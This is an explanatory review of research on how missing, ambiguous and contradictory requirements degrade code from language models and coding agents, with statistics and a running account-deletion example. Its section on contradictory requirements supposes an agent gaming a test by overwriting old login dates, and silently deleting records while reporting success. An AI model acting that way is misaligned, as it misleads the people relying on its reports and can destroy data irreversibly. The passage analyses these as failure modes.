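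A written rule removes most of this uncertainty. When all the existing code made a different choice, agents never made the desired one without guidance. They made it in 38 of 60 runs when given a code example, and in 59 of 60 when given a sentence that stated the choice and gave it priority over existing code. In four open-source projects, putting the rule in a standing instruction file raised success from 0 to 117 of 120 runs.

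Models can occasionally follow a strong default even when directly instructed not to. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found 36 failures, all in the styling of web pages, in which the code kept the model's usual pattern despite an explicit constraint against it. These are instruction-following failures, but they come from the same defaults that models use to fill in missing requirements.

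### Why people find gaps late

Nobody can write the missing sentence before noticing that it is missing. People usually look at a few results, see something wrong and add an instruction. Yang and colleagues calculate how many results they would have to inspect:

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − r × v × s)

Here c is the desired chance of discovering the requirement, r is the share of cases to which it applies, v is the share of those in which the output violates it, and s is the chance that the reader spots a violation. Suppose a requirement applies to 20% of cases, the model violates it in half of them, and the reader always notices. Then r × v × s is 0.1. For a 95% chance of discovery, n is log(0.05) / log(0.9), or about 28.4, so the reader needs 29 results.

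The manager has a harder job. Suppose the agent shows her the 1,204 accounts it plans to delete, and 2% belong to customers who connect through their own programs. If she would recognize one in four of these customers, each name she reads has a 0.02 × 1 × 0.25, or 0.005, chance of revealing the problem. She would have to read 598 names to have a 95% chance of discovering it. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, which is often untrue of real lists, but it shows why she is unlikely to find the problem by glancing at the first screen.

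### Why stating everything can fail

Putting every known requirement into the prompt supplies missing information, but models may then follow each requirement less reliably. Yang and colleagues found that models met 98.7% of requirements when each prompt contained only one. With 19 per prompt, average accuracy fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3.

In 11.4% of requirement pairs, stating one requirement reduced accuracy on the other by more than five points. For example, asking for a description of error handling made an explanation less accessible to beginners. Accuracy on other requirements fell without any obvious conflict, and GPT-4o largely stopped using analogies and examples when it had many other instructions.

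The problem persists in more recent studies, but it depends on the model and on how people arrange the instructions. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), the rate of instruction-following fell from about 0.96 with one instruction to between 0.20 and 0.60 with 20 instructions, depending on the model. Users got no warning when a model dropped an instruction.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer et al., 2026) reports a more encouraging result when each constraint applied to one section of a document. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1, even though some documents had dozens of constraints. It averaged 0.71 when fewer constraints applied to the whole document, and none of the 17 models exceeded 0.85 in that setting. The tasks involved drafting documents, and the language model that judged many of the answers agreed only moderately well with people. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest putting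 each rule next to the part of the task it governs instead of in one long list.

Long general instructions have shown little benefit for coding agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four agents with and without instruction files. The files raised the cost and number of steps per task. Developer-written files helped slightly and model-written files hurt slightly, but neither difference was statistically significant. The paper recommends including only specific instructions that the codebase doesn't already provide. Zhu and colleagues' rule fits that description because it contained a decision that the agents could not have inferred from the code.

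Leaving some requirements out of a prompt can also improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues used an automatic search to choose which requirements to state and which to leave to the model's defaults. The resulting prompts were more than 40% shorter, and average accuracy rose by 3.8%. However, each omitted requirement again depends on a default that the next model may not share. The researchers therefore recommend testing every known requirement after each change, including those the prompt leaves out.

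### Six kinds of missing information

If a specification can't contain everything, people need to know which omissions do the most harm. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this with SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues (problem reports) from open-source projects. They took 112 issues that expert reviewers had marked as seriously incomplete and sorted the reviewers' explanations into six kinds of missing information.

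The researchers then used GPT-5 to remove information from 500 issues that had been more complete. GPT-5 identified the kinds of information in each issue and wrote three versions that each left out some of those kinds. Given 700 of the rewritten issues, an agent based on Seed OSS 36B, an open-weight model, solved 23.7%, compared with 43.8% when it had the full text.

The rewriting did not always make only the intended changes. One original issue was a request for the developers of Astropy, an astronomy library, to stop converting a certain type of column automatically, with a warning first and the change in a later version. The rewrite was supposed to remove the version details, the external references and the expected behavior. It also removed most of the proposed implementation and ended with a question about whether the conversion was still needed. A reasonable reader might answer the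 question and leave the code unchanged, which would fail the tests.

### Which omissions matter most

To rank the six kinds, the researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In an invented example, an agent solves 20% of issues with neither the error message nor the expected behavior, 40% with only the error message, 30% with only the expected behavior, and 44% with both. Together the two pieces add 24 percentage points, but each adds less when the other is already there. A piece's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every order in which the pieces could be supplied.

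| Order of arrival | Error message adds | Expected behavior adds |
|---|---|---|
| Error message first | 40 − 20 = 20 | 44 − 40 = 4 |
| Expected behavior first | 44 − 30 = 14 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Average | 17 | 7 |

The averages add up to the full 24 points. For n pieces, the value of piece i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the success rate with the set of pieces S, and the sum covers every set that doesn't contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in S arrive before i. Six pieces have 720 possible orders and 64 possible combinations.

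The 700 runs were too few to measure all those combinations well, so the researchers trained statistical models to predict success from the kinds of information left in an issue. For each kind, they averaged how far it moved the predictions, whether up or down. The last column below shows each kind's share of the total.

| Missing information | Example | Share of the 112 issues | Share of total Shapley value |
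|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message | 65% | 34.0% |
| Implementation details | Which function to change | 37% | 18.4% |
| Version or environment | The Python version | 3% | 16.3% |
| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the bug | 12% | 14.3% |
| Expected behavior | The correct return value | 33% | 10.5% |
| External references | Documentation behind a dead link | 15% | 6.5% |

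Error information may rank first because an error message often names the file where the program failed, which saves the agent a search. But the ranking is only suggestive, since the confidence intervals of the six kinds of information overlap and the researchers call the order a trend. They also ignored the direction of each change, so the values show how strongly each kind of information is associated with the outcome, not that adding it always helps. The researchers let GPT-5 make error information and expected behavior vague instead of removing them entirely, so the values may understate the importance of both.

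The quality of the predictions is also uncertain. The researchers report accuracy above 80%, compared with 52% for always predicting the more common outcome. But if the agent failed on 76.3% of the rewritten issues, always predicting failure would be right 76.3% of the time, and the statistical models would improve on that baseline by much less than the reported comparison suggests.

The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often people leave out each kind of information. Its table lists 65% for error information and 33% for expected behavior, but its text reverses the two. The discrepancy affects the researchers' argument that the information people omit most often is not what agents need most. If the table is right, error information is both what people omit most often and what agents need most, so the argument loses its main example.

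Even a firm ranking would apply mainly to bug reports. The manager has no error message to include in her request. The item in the ranking closest to her case is the expected behavior, and tests for a bug fix can't measure how much harm she would suffer if the agent got that behavior wrong. The researchers later used the ranking to train a model that asks questions.

### An experiment with templates

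Onagh and Nayebi tested whether people get better code when they have to write down what they would otherwise leave out. They divided 72 participants at York University into three groups of 24. Half of each group wrote a function that suggests meeting times, and the other half wrote one that checks whether limited resources can satisfy a set of requests. The task descriptions were short and left obvious questions unanswered, such as when "typical working hours" begin.

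One group started using ChatGPT-4o right away. A second group first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. A third group had a more detailed template, which left out the headings for acceptance criteria and assumptions but added functional requirements, invariants, negative requirements, edge cases and tie-breaking rules. An invariant is a property that must hold in every valid run, for example that no two requests ever receive the same resource. A negative requirement states what the program must not do. A tie-breaking rule decides between equally valid results.

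After the participants submitted their programs, the researchers added the requirement that no meeting could start after 15:00 on a Friday or that at least one resource had to remain free. The table shows the results before and after this change. The number of tests the change broke can be calculated from the group averages in the paper.

| Result | No template | Short template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
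| Average failures in 33 hidden tests | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Invariant tests failed | 92.71% | 85.42% | 31.46% |
| Constraint tests failed | 76.49% | 71.06% | 51.36% |
| Tests of unsupported assumptions failed | 58.33% | 49.54% | 23.61% |
| Edge-case tests failed | 48.15% | 47.92% | 31.02% |
| Programs that lost working behavior after the change | 2 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| Previously passed tests that the change broke | 2 | 9 | 4 |
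| Predicted minus actual score, before the change | +22.78 points | +5.65 points | −22.20 points |
| Predicted minus actual score, after the change | +22.73 points | −17.43 points | −18.22 points |

The short template reduced failures by only 8.7%, while the full one reduced them by 47.2%. Failures on invariant tests fell most, by 66.1%. A description of a function usually focuses on what it should produce, so it is easy to forget invariants, the rules about what must stay true throughout. Participants were trained in requirements engineering, but those who had no heading for invariants apparently seldom gave the model the right ones.

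It is less clear how widely the result applies, because ChatGPT-4o was already an old model when the paper appeared. A newer agent might infer more of the missing rules or follow the written ones more reliably, and either could change the size of the benefit.

The statistics also give mixed support. A direct comparison of the three groups found a large difference that chance would rarely produce (p < 0.001). In a model that adjusted for the task, the full template led to an estimated 0.48 times as many failures as no template (confidence interval 0.24 to 0.93), but this effect was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205). The model assumes counts have no upper limit, although nobody could fail more than 33 tests, and this may have made it less precise. A real reduction seems likely, but "nearly half" is a rough estimate.

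A more serious problem is that the full template gave participants a good hint about what the hidden tests would check. The researchers sorted these tests into five categories: constraints, invariants, tie-breaking, edge cases and unsupported assumptions. Four of these appear as headings in the full template, but only constraints and assumptions appear in the short one.

The templates' headings cannot fully explain the results, because both templates had a heading for constraints, yet the full one also led to fewer failures involving constraints. Failures from unsupported assumptions fell most in the group whose template had no heading for assumptions. But the experiment cannot show how well a template works when the missing fact doesn't fit under any of its headings, such as which of two databases the user means.

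### Which headings helped

Onagh and Nayebi also used odds ratios to estimate how strongly each element of a specification was associated with passing a test. The odds of passing are the number of passed tests divided by the number of failed ones, and an odds ratio above 1 means the odds are better when the specification contains the element.

| Element in the specification | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
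| Functional requirements | 2.80 |
| Invariants | 2.62 |
| Negative requirements | 2.62 |
| Tie-breaking rules | 1.99 |
| Exception handling | 1.48 |
| Constraints | 1.36 (not significant) |
| Acceptance criteria | 0.37 |

The odds ratio of 2.80 for functional requirements compares the two groups as a whole, because only the full template had that heading. The group with the full template passed about 519 tests and failed 273 (odds of 1.90), while the group with the short template passed 320 and failed 472 (odds of 0.678). Dividing the first odds by the second gives the same 2.80. The people who wrote functional requirements also wrote invariants, negative requirements and edge cases, so their effects cannot be separated, and the ratios do not show which to write first.

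The low figure for acceptance criteria has the same cause. Only the short template asked for them, and 0.37 is close to the reciprocal of 2.80. The researchers suggest that acceptance criteria appeared more often in harder specifications. But both groups had the same tasks, so the difference between the templates is a simpler explanation, and the low figure doesn't show that acceptance criteria do harm.

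### Changes and confidence

The full template did not make programs safer to change. Four programs in that group lost behavior that had worked before, compared with two in each of the other groups. The researchers describe the losses in the full-template group as shallower, and the affected programs there lost an average of one test each, compared with 4.5 in the short-template group. But the two affected programs in the group without a template also lost one test each. The claim of shallower losses therefore depends on two participants in the short-template group who lost nine tests between them, which is too little evidence for a general rule. A longer specification does create more text to update when a requirement changes.

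People with the full template underestimated their scores by almost as much as people without a template overestimated theirs. Before the change, the group with the short template judged its work most accurately. Writing down many ways to fail may make people notice how much could still be wrong. Underconfidence wastes time on extra checks, but it is safer than overconfidence when the work involves running a deletion on real accounts.

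### A template for the manager's request

*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) offers a broader set of prompts, with 40 practices that help developers find gaps before an agent fills them. The paper notes that once the code exists, it is hard to tell which assumptions were the developer's own. Applying just a few of the York headings changes the manager's sentence considerably.

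| Heading | Question for the manager | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Functional requirement | What does "remove" do? | It blocks logins and keeps all records |
| Constraint | Who counts as inactive? | Anyone with no activity for ninety days, either by login or through a program |
| Invariant | What must be true after every run? | Every order still belongs to an existing customer record |
| Negative requirement | What must the program never do? | Deactivate a customer under contract |
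| Edge case | What if an account has no login date? | Count from the day it was opened |
| Tie-breaking rule | If a customer has two inactive accounts and may keep one, which stays? | The one with the latest order |

The agent's command is written in SQL, where comparing a missing date with another date gives neither true nor false. A command that selects accounts by their last login therefore skips any account without a login date, which few managers would guess. Accounts that were opened but never used would stay active indefinitely, although they may be the first ones the manager had in mind.

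Some missing information can be supplied in a test instead of the prompt, where it would compete with other text for the model's attention. For example, the invariant that every order has a customer record can become a test that fails if it finds an order without one. The test still works after a switch to a model with different defaults.

The template can't supply facts that the manager doesn't have. If she doesn't know that some customers connect through their own programs, she will write "no login for ninety days" and think she has been precise. A colleague from sales or engineering can at least read that line and correct it, which nobody could do when the number was only in the agent's command. The headings also don't cover what the agent may do, such as whether it may access the production database at all.

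## Ambiguous wording

A specification can contain every fact the agent needs and still fail because a word has more than one meaning. For example, a manager may know exactly what should happen to inactive users but not notice that "remove" can be read in more than one way.

### A definition for code

Some ambiguities in English never affect a program. "An administrator must approve every deletion" has two meanings, but they amount to the same thing in a company that allows only one administrator. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, therefore define ambiguity by its effect on the program. A requirement R is ambiguous for code generation only if

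∃ I, I′ ∈ 𝕀(R) such that F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x) for some input x

Here 𝕀(R) is the set of plausible interpretations of R, and F_I(x) is the output for input x under interpretation I. At least two plausible interpretations must lead to different outputs on at least one input.

One example is a request to "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list of integers and keep the rest in order. Given [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], a program that drops every number occurring more than once returns [1, 3, 5], while one that keeps the first copy of each number returns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Both return [1, 2, 3] when the input is [1, 2, 3], so a user who tries only that list won't notice the difference.

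To apply the formula, people must judge which interpretations are plausible, which can be hard. Another request is to return "the product of the digits" of a number. For 3526 the answer is 180, but the paper's other interpretation multiplies only the odd digits and gives 15. Hardly any reader would think of odd digits. The paper calls this vagueness, but the request is just missing the word "odd".

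An input that separates two interpretations can also be hard to find. In "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", the word "it" may refer to the sorted list or the original one. According to the paper, its two programs return [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and [4, 3, 1, 2, 5] for the input [4, 3, 3, 1, 2, 5, 1]. But in the standard version of Python, a test with this input would miss the ambiguity, because the second program also returns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Small integers happen to come out of a set in that order.

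### How the Orchid benchmark works

The researchers built a benchmark called Orchid from 1,304 existing tasks, 164 from HumanEval and 1,140 from BigCodeBench, two widely used collections. Each task asks for one Python function and has four ambiguous variants, one each for lexical ambiguity, syntactic ambiguity, semantic ambiguity and vagueness. The researchers used the same tests and settings for the original and its variants, so the comparison isolates the effect of the wording.

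DeepSeek-V3 wrote the 5,216 variants. One copy of the model inserted the ambiguity, a second judged the result, and a third listed the plausible interpretations. People then individually checked 1,312 of the variants but not the other 3,904. The checked variants covered all the HumanEval tasks and the first 164 from BigCodeBench, and checking them took more than 246 hours, or about 11 minutes each.

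### Changes in Pass@1

Six models answered every request five times. The table gives Pass@1 for the original wording and the change in percentage points for each type of ambiguity, using only the variants that people checked. Each cell gives the HumanEval figure first, then the BigCodeBench figure.

| Model and release date | Original | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
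| GPT-4, March 2023 | 72.7 / 45.2 | −8.8 / −29.1 | −3.7 / −28.7 | −6.3 / −30.1 | −12.6 / −29.3 |
| CodeLlama, August 2023 | 33.7 / 6.2 | −4.4 / −1.3 | −2.9 / −1.3 | −2.3 / −1.6 | −7.1 / −0.5 |
| Claude 3.5, June 2024 | 76.7 / 41.2 | −8.7 / −6.7 | −31.1 / +0.2 | −2.4 / −4.0 | −8.8 / −3.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, September 2024 | 69.2 / 42.8 | −6.6 / −3.2 | −3.8 / +1.7 | −2.9 / −7.6 | −9.2 / +0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 81.2 / 48.1 | −4.0 / −8.8 | −2.3 / −0.4 | −7.1 / −6.0 | −11.5 / −4.0 |
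| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 77.7 / 33.9 | −1.1 / −4.3 | −1.6 / 0.0 | −4.0 / −10.1 | −4.4 / −2.3 |

The paper reports an average drop of 7.22 points across all the tasks, including the unchecked ones. GPT-4 accounts for about half of that, and without it the average drop is about 4.2 points.

GPT-4's results on BigCodeBench look suspicious because it lost about 29 points whatever the type of ambiguity, while no other model lost much more than 10 on the same variants. If GPT-4 were misunderstanding the wording, its losses would probably vary by type, as they did on HumanEval. The uniform loss suggests that the rewritten prompts caused some other problem, perhaps in how the experiment extracted GPT-4's code from its answers. The paper instead treats the drop as evidence that strong models can be fragile. Claude 3.5's loss of 31.1 points from syntactic ambiguity is also odd, since the same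 type had no effect on its BigCodeBench results.

No type of ambiguous wording is worst for every model. On HumanEval, vagueness hurt five of the six models most, which makes sense if many of the vague variants leave out a fact, as the digits task does. On the checked BigCodeBench tasks, semantic ambiguity was worst for four models and lexical ambiguity for two. Small differences deserve little weight, because one percentage point is fewer than two tasks out of 164.

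All six models are old, and they wrote single functions without a codebase that could have shown them what a word meant.

### Disagreement between runs

Yang, Hu and colleagues measured how much a model's answers to the same request vary by comparing every pair of answers. The conflict rate is the share of pairs whose results differ on at least one test. Five answers make ten pairs, so if three programs remove every copy of a repeated number and two keep the first copy, six pairs conflict and the rate is 60%.

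| Model | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, ambiguous | BigCodeBench, original | BigCodeBench, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14.1% | 28.3% | 22.8% | 31.4% |
| CodeLlama | 24.0% | 38.6% | 50.1% | 47.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 16.8% | 21.2% | 12.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 22.1% | 16.9% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8% | 17.5% | 17.1% | 26.2% |

Ambiguity raised the rate of disagreement between a model's answers in nine of the ten comparisons. A model's answers also differ when the request is clear, because some contain ordinary coding errors, so only the increase can reflect the new wording. The measure records which tests each program passes, so it counts two programs as agreeing if they fail the same tests in different ways.

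The user of a coding agent normally sees one run. If a manager's request leads to deactivated accounts in three runs out of five and deleted accounts in the other two, she gets one of these results and no hint that the other was likely. A successful trial on a staging copy doesn't protect her if she starts a new session for production, because the agent may interpret the request differently. A colleague who reuses her prompt faces the same risk. The manager could reduce this risk by having the agent write a script, checking what the script does on the staging copy, and running that same script in production.

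The researchers recommend generating several solutions for the same requirement and treating differences in their behavior as a warning that the requirement may be ambiguous. This may work better than asking the model directly, since the models in their study also flagged many clear requirements as ambiguous.

### When every run agrees

Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence than disagreement. If a share p of runs follows one interpretation and the rest follow another, two runs chosen at random differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is highest, at 50%, when the runs split evenly, and it is zero when they all follow the same interpretation, even if that interpretation is wrong.

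Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, found both patterns in DeepSeek-V3. One task was to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". Only 10% of the model's programs correctly performed both steps in sequence, while the other 90% swapped the case of the consonants alone. At these rates, two runs would differ 18% of the time, though most runs were wrong. Inserting "Additionally" before the second step made every program correct.

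The other task was to delete "repeating" connections from a network, which could mean deleting every connection that appears more than once or deleting only the extra copies. All 20 programs deleted only the extra copies, although the request included an example that clearly showed the first meaning. A user who compared the 20 programs' results would have found no conflict.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on ambiguous versions of 378 short Python tasks. Pass@1 fell by 36 to 39 points, and it fell much further on contradictory versions. Yet on 50% to 73% of the ambiguous tasks, depending on the model, all ten generated programs behaved alike.

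For GPT-4.1-mini, all ten programs agreed on 50.3% of the ambiguous tasks, but almost half of these agreements were on a wrong answer. These wrong agreements made up 23.0% of the ambiguous tasks, compared with 11.1% of tasks with the original wording. Some of the original descriptions were already ambiguous. In one, the task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, but only the largest integer passes the tests.

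Additional runs reduce uncertainty slowly. By the formula in the paper, if ten runs agree, up to 26% of future runs could still behave differently, at 95% confidence. Lowering that figure to 1% takes about 300 agreeing runs. Even then, the user learns only that the model is consistent. With 25 attempts per task, the share of tasks with at least one correct program was still more than 33 percentage points lower with ambiguous wording than with the original wording.

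The drops here are far larger than most of those in Orchid, probably more because of the rewritten tasks than because of the models. The effect of a deliberately inserted ambiguity depends on how strongly the new wording favors the wrong interpretation, so quoting any one figure as the effect of ambiguity in general is risky.

### Requests that people wrote for other people

Requests that nobody altered on purpose avoid part of this problem. For *PrepBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 306 exercises from a weekly series for people who clean and combine tables of data. They tested ten models on the original requests and on versions that resolved the ambiguities. Clear wording raised accuracy by 27 to 56 percentage points. GPT-5.1-Codex, the strongest model in the study, gained the most and reached 85.3%. These models, like those Richter and Papadakis tested, date from 2025 or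 earlier, and current models may be better at guessing what an ambiguous request means.

Typical ambiguous terms included "average price", which can mean a simple or a weighted average. If a shop sells one item at $10 and nine at $20, the simple average of the two prices is $15, but the average per item sold is $19. "Sales" could refer to a column of amounts or a column of counts. Clarification helped more with terms that needed a definition, such as "recent records", than with column names, because the models could often work out the right column from the tables.

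The paper uses "ambiguity" broadly. In its example shipping rule, fragile items cost $5 to ship and orders of $100 or more cost $3. The rule gives no fee for a sturdy item worth $50, which is an omission, and two fees for a fragile item worth $200, which comes close to a contradiction. Such gaps and conflicts in the rules, together with unclear boundaries, make up 48.5% of the recorded ambiguities.

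The gains may also overstate the effect of clear wording. GPT-5.1 drafted the clear versions using working solutions and may have made the tasks easier in other ways. The researchers then checked the drafts by testing whether GPT-5.1-Codex could solve them, which may have favored the model that gained the most. But the smallest gain was still 27 points, so wording that a human reader might accept can cause many failures.

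### Flawed style with a recoverable meaning

A clumsily written requirement is not always ambiguous in Orchid's sense. Villamizar and colleagues tested whether requirement smells lead to worse code, and one sentence from their experiment was "It must be decided if the player re-rolls the dice." The passive voice leaves out who decides, but in a dice game that is obviously the player.

They used 74 requirements for four simple games and rewrote some of them to contain one smell each. For each game they made five sets of requirements with increasing numbers of smells, from none to 17 out of 25 requirements in the dice game. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote five programs for every set, starting from the same Java outline. The table shows the average share of tests the programs passed.

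| Game | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | Between 74.4% and 80.0%, with no clear trend | From 88.0% without smells to 77.6% with the most |
| Arkanoid | Above 88% throughout | Above 90% throughout |
| Snake | From 71.4% to 67.1% | From 64.3% to 52.9% |
| Scopa | From 72.5% to 57.5% | Between 81.3% and 90.0%, with no clear trend |

None of the correlations between the number of smells and the pass rate remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and with only five results per correlation, none could have. The correction required a p-value below 0.0033. Five results can fall in 120 different orders, so even a decline at every step has a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or 0.0167. DeepSeek-V3's average declined at every step in two games, the strongest result this design could produce. The experiment therefore can't rule out a real loss of several points.

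No category of smell was consistently more harmful than the others. These data were also limited, because the snake game had only two smelly requirements per category.

The smells also differed in how much meaning they removed, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to any one. A model can easily infer who decides about the re-roll when the wording leaves that out. But when "sufficient to win" replaces a number of points, the model can recover the number only from another requirement.

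The study builds on *On the Impact of Requirements Smells in Prompts* (Vogelsang, Korn and colleagues, 2025), which used the same four games plus Pong. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 received requirements and finished code, and had to decide whether the code implemented each requirement and on which lines. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of smelly requirements lowered accuracy in deciding whether a requirement was implemented by about one point. This effect was statistically significant, but the effect on finding the right lines was not.

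GPT-4o was correct on 98% of the requirements with syntactic smells, such as passive voice and negative phrases, but only 83% of those with semantic smells. Almost half of the semantic smells were contradictions in logic or numbers, and the rest were ambiguities, so these smells mostly changed or obscured the meaning. Llama 3.1 also did best on syntactic smells, with 91%, but did worst on lexical smells, such as subjective words, with 83%.

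Evidence from style changes in ordinary prompts supports the same conclusion. In *Code Roulette* (2025), synonyms and paraphrases changed the generated code much less than typos did. The study measured how similar the programs were, not whether they worked, and its highest typo rate made the prompts almost unreadable.

Surface features aren't strong predictors of success on larger tasks either. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) tried to predict from 45,769 tasks whether an agent would succeed at least once in up to eight attempts. They measured 27 features of the prompt's language, including its length, pronouns per sentence and chains of "and" and "or". Given one solved and one unsolved task, a model using only these features ranked the solved one higher 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model using features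 of the codebase and the correct solution instead did so 86.1% of the time, and adding the language features raised this only to 86.3%.

Language seemed to matter more for tasks of medium difficulty than for the hardest ones. At least one language feature was among the five strongest influences on the prediction for 70.3% of the medium tasks, compared with 6.8% of the hardest. This is partly because the researchers formed the medium group from tasks with predictions close to the average, where the other features were weak or canceled each other out.

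The researchers also stress that they measured conditions that can lead to ambiguity, not ambiguity itself. A sentence full of pronouns may be clear, and "remove inactive users" is ambiguous even though it contains no pronouns. Counting pronouns therefore can't show how much damage ambiguity does in large projects.

The manager could describe a case on which the interpretations differ, which would help more than polishing the grammar of her request. For example, she could write that after the run, a customer with two orders who last logged in a year ago can no longer log in, but the customer's record and both orders are still there. Examples seem to help. In Richter and Papadakis' experiment, unclear wording lowered scores by only 5 to 13 points on HumanEval tasks, which include sample inputs and outputs. But DeepSeek-V3 did not follow the example about repeating connections, so she should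 also state the rule in words: "Block their logins and delete nothing."

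## Contradictory requirements

Two instructions can each be clear and still be impossible to follow together. Suppose the manager types "Delete the records of all users who have not logged in for ninety days", and the project's AGENTS.md contains the line "Keep all customer records for seven years." The agent cannot follow both instructions for a customer who last logged in a year ago.

### What an agent can do

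An agent can follow one instruction without mentioning the other. If it follows the request, it deletes the 1,204 records and reports success, and the manager may first hear about the retention rule from an auditor. If it follows the rule, it deletes only records older than seven years, perhaps none, and she may believe the cleanup is done.

The agent can also combine the two requirements, for example by copying the customer records to an archive file and then deleting them from the database. The company still has the data, but the orders in the database no longer point to a customer record. The legal team would have to decide whether an archive file counts as keeping the records.

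A third possibility is that the agent satisfies whichever instruction has a test. Suppose one test fails whenever the user table contains an old login date, and no test covers retention. The agent can make every test pass by deleting the records, but it can also do so by overwriting the old dates with today's, which satisfies neither instruction.

Finally, the agent can stop, quote both sentences and ask which one applies. This takes the manager a minute and leaves the decision to someone entitled to make it. The agent could instead settle the conflict itself and say so in its final message. That is nearly as helpful when somebody can undo the work, but after a deletion the message can't prevent the loss.

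*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how models respond to conflicting instructions, though on writing tasks such as emails. One instruction, for example, asked for exactly five sentences and also for at least ten. When instructions contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned them in 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and stating how it had resolved them in 9%. Both models usually recognized a conflict when asked directly whether there was one, so they often failed to mention conflicts they could have noticed. Telling GPT-4o to check for conflicts first raised the rate at which it asked for clarification from 1% to 96%, but it then also asked about 40% of the instructions that had no conflict.

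### Three defects compared on the same tasks

Larbi and colleagues measured how contradictory, incomplete and ambiguous task descriptions affect the code that models write, though the models they tested are now old. They took descriptions from HumanEval and from MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python problems for beginners, and had GPT-4 write a version of each with each defect. Five researchers reviewed every version and judged 85% natural and 93% to contain the intended defect. The team then corrected the versions that failed by hand.

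Seven models each wrote one program for each description, and the researchers ran the benchmarks' original tests on these programs. The table shows Pass@1 in percent, with HumanEval first and MBPP second.

| Model | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 37.8 / 31.9 | 25.0 / 19.6 | 24.4 / 20.3 | 4.3 / 13.6 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.0 / 37.1 | 29.3 / 21.7 | 26.8 / 22.6 | 4.9 / 17.7 |
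| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 75.6 / 43.8 | 53.0 / 27.8 | 41.5 / 28.0 | 8.5 / 26.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 71.3 / 46.5 | 48.8 / 30.3 | 44.5 / 29.9 | 9.1 / 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.3 / 46.8 | 56.1 / 29.4 | 54.9 / 30.2 | 4.3 / 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.0 / 50.3 | 61.1 / 31.2 | 56.1 / 32.8 | 8.5 / 14.7 |
| GPT-4 | 73.8 / 38.6 | 45.1 / 10.4 | 34.8 / 15.6 | 6.7 / 8.4 |

The paper summarizes the effect of flawed descriptions as a drop of 20–40%, which understates its results. On HumanEval, contradictions lowered the scores of six of the seven models by more than 40 percentage points. GPT-4 fell from 73.8% to 6.7%, and Qwen2.5 32B, which scored highest on the original tasks, fell the most, by 77.5 points. The drops on MBPP were smaller, and contradictions lowered the score of DeepSeek Coder 6.7B only slightly more than omissions did.

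A program can fail by crashing or by running normally and giving a wrong result. The next table averages the seven models' results.

| Benchmark and description | Correct | Ran but wrong | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, original | 67.7% | 25.5% | 6.8% |
| HumanEval, incomplete | 45.5% | 44.8% | 9.7% |
| HumanEval, ambiguous | 40.4% | 47.9% | 11.7% |
| HumanEval, contradictory | 6.6% | 71.2% | 22.2% |
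| MBPP, original | 42.1% | 35.9% | 21.9% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 24.3% | 41.9% | 33.8% |
| MBPP, ambiguous | 25.6% | 40.1% | 34.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 17.0% | 54.2% | 28.8% |

Contradictions mostly led to programs that ran but gave wrong results. For GPT-4 on HumanEval, the share of such programs rose from 24.4% to 89%. A user notices a crash at once but may rely on a wrong result for months. With incomplete MBPP descriptions, by contrast, additional crashes accounted for about nine tenths of the loss in Pass@1 for the six models other than GPT-4.

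The researchers also classified 3,114 errors from the larger models. Of these, 2,573 were type errors, which Python raises when a program uses the wrong kind of value or calls a function with the wrong number of arguments. Incomplete descriptions led to the largest share of them, 37.3%, probably because the tests still supplied an argument that the description no longer mentioned.

The paper also links each defect to particular kinds of error, but its figures don't support the link for contradictions. It associates them with name errors and value errors, yet the original descriptions produced more of both. Every model crashed more often on contradictory descriptions than on the originals, but the error table implies only about 390 errors for the contradictory descriptions and 670 for the originals. Unless many crashes were of types that the table leaves out, either the crash rates or the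 error counts are wrong.

### What the original tests can measure

The tests in this experiment check what the description asked for before GPT-4 changed it. One HumanEval task was to return the length of a string. The contradictory version asks for the length "in string format", and its first line says that the function returns a string. For "abc", a model that follows this version returns the string "3" and fails the test, which expects the number 3.

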